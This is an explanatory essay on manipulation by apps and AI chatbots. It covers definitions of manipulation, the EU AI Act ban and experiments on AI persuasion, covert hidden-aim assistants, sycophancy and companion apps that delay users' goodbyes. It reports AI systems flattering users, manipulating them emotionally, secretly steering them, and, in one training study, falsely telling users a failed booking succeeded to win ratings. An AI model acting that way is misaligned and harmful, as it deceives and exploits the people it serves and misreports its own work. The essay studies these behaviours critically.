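Suppose a savings app detects that late at night, when he is anxious, a man makes decisions he would otherwise put off. At one in the morning, it sends him a frightening message about poverty in old age. He starts to save and is better off by his own standards. He feels no distress and never learns why the message came when it did. Whether the app still did something wrong depends on what makes manipulation wrong.

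The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation, in a passage Carroll and colleagues quote, as influencing someone intentionally and covertly by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". They argue that people cannot consent to an influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist one they don't want, so hidden influence undermines their autonomy, meaning their ability to run their own lives. On this view, the man's ignorance doesn't excuse the app, because it meant he never had a chance to object.

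One difficulty with defining manipulation as hidden influence is that hidden influence is very common. Few shoppers know why the milk is at the back of the shop, and many would not care. Requiring that the influence exploit a vulnerability narrows the definition, but doesn't settle what counts as a vulnerability. Anxiety at one in the morning seems a clear case, but a preference for products at eye level is less clear.

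According to Franklin and colleagues, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a right not to be manipulated and regards influence as manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The message about poverty probably qualifies, since it relies on fear at a bad hour. But Arad and Rubinstein report that Sunstein considers most nudges not manipulative and thinks governments should be open about the ones they use. Where a worry remains, he would weigh the benefits against the harm of a light manipulation. He also thinks a default can increase autonomy by freeing people to concentrate on decisions they care about more.

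This would allow the company to defend the app by pointing to the man's savings. The defence would be stronger if someone outside the company had judged that he needed to save, because a company that profits from deposits has an obvious reason to overestimate the benefit.

In *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, the psychologist Shafir (2015) argues that being manipulated is an unavoidable part of human life, and that when well-meaning people, out of respect for autonomy, refuse to manipulate others, they leave everyone at the mercy of those with worse motives. Shafir thinks governments should regulate egregious and harmful manipulation, and be more willing to manipulate people for their own good.

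A stricter critic could say that manipulation is wrong only when it does harm. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone overall only if they would have been better off without it. The man would not have been better off, so on this view the app did nothing wrong. This view usefully avoids the long dispute about what manipulation is. It also fits the fact that most people don't mind a bowl of fruit beside the till.

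The stricter critic can still object to the app's general practice. Suppose such messages leave nine people in ten better off by 5, but lead the tenth to lock away rent money, which leaves that person worse off by 60. The average effect is (9 × 5 − 60)/10 = −1.5, so the company should stop. But this is no reason to object on behalf of the man who gained. Anyone who still thinks the app treated him badly must believe the process matters in itself.

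People seem to value privacy partly for its own sake. Most would object to a neighbour secretly reading their diary, even if they never found out and the neighbour never told anyone. Many would still object if they were guaranteed that no trouble would follow, so the objection is probably not just a fear of the trouble that people who read diaries usually cause sooner or later.

If welfare depends on a person's own considered preferences, whether the man lost anything depends on what he would have said beforehand. If he would have said that he didn't care how anyone got him to save, m is zero and he has lost nothing. If he would have said that he would rather save less than have an app use his fears to persuade him, he has lost something without feeling it. Some philosophers deny that a person's life can go worse in a way they never experience. They could still accept that the app *wronged*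 the man, by treating him in a way he was entitled to refuse, without making him worse off.

To measure m, researchers would have to ask people in advance, because people can't react to influence they never discover. For example, researchers could offer them a slightly worse service with a guarantee against hidden influence. The students' choice between labels and music was similar, but it concerned a policy for everyone, and they gave up nothing by following their principles.

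### What the European ban requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some manipulation by AI systems outright, and the ban has applied since February 2025. It covers a system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
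- As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes them or others significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can build up over time. The company need not have intended it. The final law covers more methods and more kinds of harm than the 2021 draft that Franklin and colleagues quote, which mentioned only subliminal techniques and physical or psychological harm.

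The savings app might well meet the first three conditions, but it would escape the ban because the man gained. The video app in the earlier example would also escape, since an average loss of 1 is hardly significant. The ban therefore covers manipulation only when it has serious consequences, even if people object to the process itself. It does apply to harmful manipulation that the victim never notices, but somebody has to notice it before a regulator can act, which is difficult when users cannot see what the system shows to others.

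European law treats manipulation inconsistently. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and does not require proof of harm. The rule targets things like misleading buttons and repeated requests to change a setting. It is less clear whether it could apply to a recommender's choice of video.

The AI Act's higher threshold, which requires harm, is reasonable because scholars cannot agree on what manipulation is. Without that requirement, the ban could threaten a good deal of ordinary advertising, and a company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Milder rules, such as a duty to explain a technique or let people switch it off, would better address the objection to the process, because hidden influence takes away people's chance to refuse and these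 rules would restore it.

The Act's threshold of significant harm works least well for small losses spread over many people. If an app's tricks cost each of ten million users the equivalent of a dollar a month, no single user suffers significant harm, but together they lose $120 million a year. The Act refers to harm to groups as well as to individuals, but it does not specify whether millions of trivial losses add up to a significant one.

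## Chatbots that persuade and flatter

A savings app can frighten a man at one in the morning with only good timing and an alarming message. A chatbot could also tailor the message to what he had told it about his rent and his job, and respond if he said he couldn't afford to save this year.

A chatbot writes its text during the conversation, while a recommender can only choose from a catalogue, so a chatbot can tailor each sentence to one person and change course when an argument fails. It also learns from what people tell it, which can reveal more than their clicks. Because nobody else receives the same message, regulators have no advertisement to put in a public repository.

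### Reasons and weaknesses

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to replace her old boiler. It could address her worry about the cost by estimating how much a new one would save her each year, a figure she can check. Or it could tell her that her neighbours have all switched and that she will feel foolish if she waits. The second approach would persuade her just as well if the new boiler were a bad one, which suggests that it relies on a weakness rather than on reasons.

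A false statistic is harder to classify because it looks like a reason, and someone who believes it may be misinformed without being irrational. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) deals with such difficulties by separately measuring how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Most experiments measure only the change, which doesn't show how the chatbot achieved it.

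### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time.

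The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
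| Debaters who returned for coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage in the policy debates seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness closely (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims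 did (R² = 0.75).

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases, the AI would be arguing effectively. The third possibility is that people take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing them, a shortcut that an AI could exploit. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

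Participants had little protection against false claims. Those whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a partner who made 37 claims would make one about every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

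### Correcting false beliefs

AI's ability to persuade can also help people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A drop of that size would move a typical person down about 17 places in a group of 100 people ranked by how strongly they believe such theories.

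A chatbot is well suited to correcting false beliefs because it can respond to the specific details that convince a particular believer, which few friends or relatives could do. If its facts are right, it persuades with reasons, and the believer benefits by their own standards, since few people want to be wrong. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, so the method works for falsehoods too.

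Cheap persuasion from chatbots could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals. It could also strengthen those rivals, or the companies that decide which positions their models can be used to promote.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

People usually know that a canvasser wants something from them, but they may assume that an assistant is on their side. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when it isn't. They gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions, either about what to buy or about how to handle an emotional problem such as a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an excessive purchase or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after discussing them with one of three assistants:

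- The first tried to help the user.
- The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a harmful option.
- The third had the same kind of aim, plus a set of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| Change in preferred option | Helpful | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
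| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives a slightly different set of financial figures, including 35.8 per cent for the helpful assistant, but the gap remains large.

Giving the assistant tactics did not increase harmful switches. Such tactics may still be useful, because the assistant with only a hidden aim could use them without being given them. But they may have made the assistant seem more suspicious. In the financial decisions, 29 per cent of people who talked to the assistant given tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 per cent of those who talked to the one with only a hidden aim. Most people still found both assistants helpful.

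Misplaced trust explains the results at least as well as Sabour and colleagues' interpretation, that AI can exploit cognitive biases and emotional vulnerabilities. Participants could not inspect the imaginary products, so it was reasonable to rely on an assistant that seemed to know about them. Like the shoppers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, they went wrong because they misunderstood the adviser's position. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial switches, which hints at a weakness, but the researchers examined many traits, so this link could be due to chance. People might also have been more careful with their own money.

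### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company could give a popular chatbot a hidden political aim. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. That was easy to notice, and Velez and colleagues tested whether a subtler attempt would work.

Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and gave people four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against the first group's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

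| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in overall attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical amount of text about basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The 1-point shift could easily be chance, and the shift in overall attitude was only just statistically significant.

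The effect was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of them. After five weeks, the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument shifted the views of the people it did reach by only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as the open conversation.

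The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately but measured the effect of some covert arguments weeks later. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14. That is only two-fifths of the open conversation's effect, and the estimate is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign who had a recent opening.

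Users who received covert arguments seem to have noticed something, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they did not use it less during the experiment. A company that pushed harder would probably have more influence but would also be easier to catch. Outsiders could look for covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers became more political.

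These results are evidence against the idea that a company could quietly change many people's politics with a secret instruction, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds of hidden influence. The experiment covered one policy, and the chatbot was deliberately restrained. Its developers had not trained it to be more persuasive, which a determined company might do. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content.

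The main limit is that the chatbot could influence people only when the conversation gave it an opportunity. In a separate test, the same team paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably, while a comparison group's chatbot gave a balanced view. The first group's attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Sabour and colleagues' participants also discussed the decision that the assistant was meant to influence. Hidden influence is therefore a greater concern when users raise the subject themselves, such as when they ask what to buy.

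None of this shows that the chatbot exploited a bias. The open conversation is evidence of effective argument. The covert version would count as manipulation under definitions that focus on concealment, but the chatbot might still have given good reasons.

### How training on approval rewards flattery

A chatbot can also serve people badly without any hidden instruction. It may flatter users or agree with them too much, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. Training on users' approval can encourage this.

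Suppose 100 amateur novelists each show a chapter to a chatbot, and 55 would press the thumbs-up button if it pointed out a hole in the plot, while 75 would if it praised the chapter. Training the chatbot to give more answers that rate well will make it praise more, even though nobody asked for flattery. Honest criticism might get the higher ratings if the novelists gave them a year later, after hearing from publishers, but immediate ratings, like clicks, can't reflect what people learn afterwards.

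In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed.

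Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when users' ratings are good.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on the ratings of simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse, and some rated the chatbot highly for encouraging them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking system failed. The chatbot learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, because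 admitting the error led to bad ratings.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the first setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these vulnerable users from the information it had about them and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave the rest appropriate advice. This would be hard to detect, because an inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

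Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training made the model score better on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking example, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

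The training covered only one or two exchanges at a time, so the behavior didn't require a long-term plan to change users' preferences. But the study had no human participants, and the researchers decided which users would reward bad advice. It therefore shows that a model trained on user approval can learn to find and exploit a weakness if a few users have one, but not how many real users do.

### What flattery does to judgement

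*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The study also tested the models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

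Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how flattering chatbots affect users. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that did not automatically take their side. On seven-point scales, those who used the flattering chatbot felt about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

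This is fairly good evidence that a chatbot can benefit from people's liking for agreement. It is weaker evidence of harm, because nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. But in the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where forum users had judged the poster to be at fault, and flattery had even larger effects. Telling participants the advice came from an AI instead of a person made no clear difference.

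Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared flattering advice with no advice and reached a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30 economic tasks, such as how to invest or how much to share with a stranger. Each person said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's view than against it.

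The chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and in tasks with a correct answer it also improved accuracy by 0.12. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that people's choices would move further apart. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, the convergence largely disappeared, but people did not end up further apart than those who had no chatbot.

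Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn something from the advice and allow for the flattery, as you might discount praise from a friend who likes every book. The type of question probably matters too. A chatbot can have more information about investing than its user does, but it gets only one side of a quarrel, so it has less to offer there besides agreement.

The two studies also suggest that users may resist a cut in flattery without wanting more of it, which could affect whether companies make chatbots ever more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people trusted an objective assistant less than the ordinary one and were less satisfied with it, but they did not rate two versions that flattered more than the ordinary one significantly differently from it.

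Flattery can mislead even people who reason perfectly from what they know. Suppose a man thinks his theory of physics has an even chance of being right, and believes a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a right theory as with a wrong one. After five independent agreements, these beliefs imply odds of 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, that he is right, so he becomes 97 per cent confident. But if the chatbot would have agreed whatever he said, its answers are not evidence, and he should still be at 50 per cent. His only mistake was to believe that the chatbot was more likely to agree if he was right.

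*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops this idea by simulating repeated conversations with a chatbot. Simulated users who suspected flattery were much less likely to become convinced of something false, but the risk remained because they were unsure how much the chatbot was flattering them. Warning users about flattery may therefore reduce this risk without eliminating it.

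Few studies have followed people for long. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed participants for several weeks as they discussed personal dilemmas. Flattering AI consistently made them feel good in the moment, but it did not make them more intellectually humble or help them feel more connected to the people in their lives, as a friend's support might have.

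### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. Users often say goodbye before leaving, which gives the app a chance to stop them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had an AI play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps and then say goodbye.

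On five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of the replies were manipulative. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the companion would suffer if abandoned. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no such replies, so companion software can work without them. The audit does not show whether the companies wanted these replies. Several apps let users talk to a range of characters, some of which may have clingy personalities.

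The researchers then tested similar replies on 1,161 adults. After a 15-minute chat, participants had to send a goodbye message and could then leave or keep chatting. A different group read the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a scale with a midpoint of 50.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra time (seconds) | Wish to stop using the app |
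|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, but guilt did not explain why, even when the companion begged. De Freitas and colleagues found that anger explained some of the extra messages, because people stayed to object, and that curiosity explained why the hint worked. Many others replied out of politeness. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75 per cent repeated that they wanted to leave.

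Of the chatbot experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence of an exploited weakness. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint increased their curiosity but not how much they expected to enjoy the rest of the conversation. Participants lost little time, less than a minute and a half even with the most effective reply, and they had said goodbye only because the researchers told them to. Someone who uses a companion app every night could lose more time, and a lonely person who has used one for months might respond more strongly to guilt.

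Begging and grabbing made people more likely to want to quit the app, which gives companies a reason to avoid these tactics. The hint was by far the most effective at keeping people there, and it did not make them more likely to want to quit.
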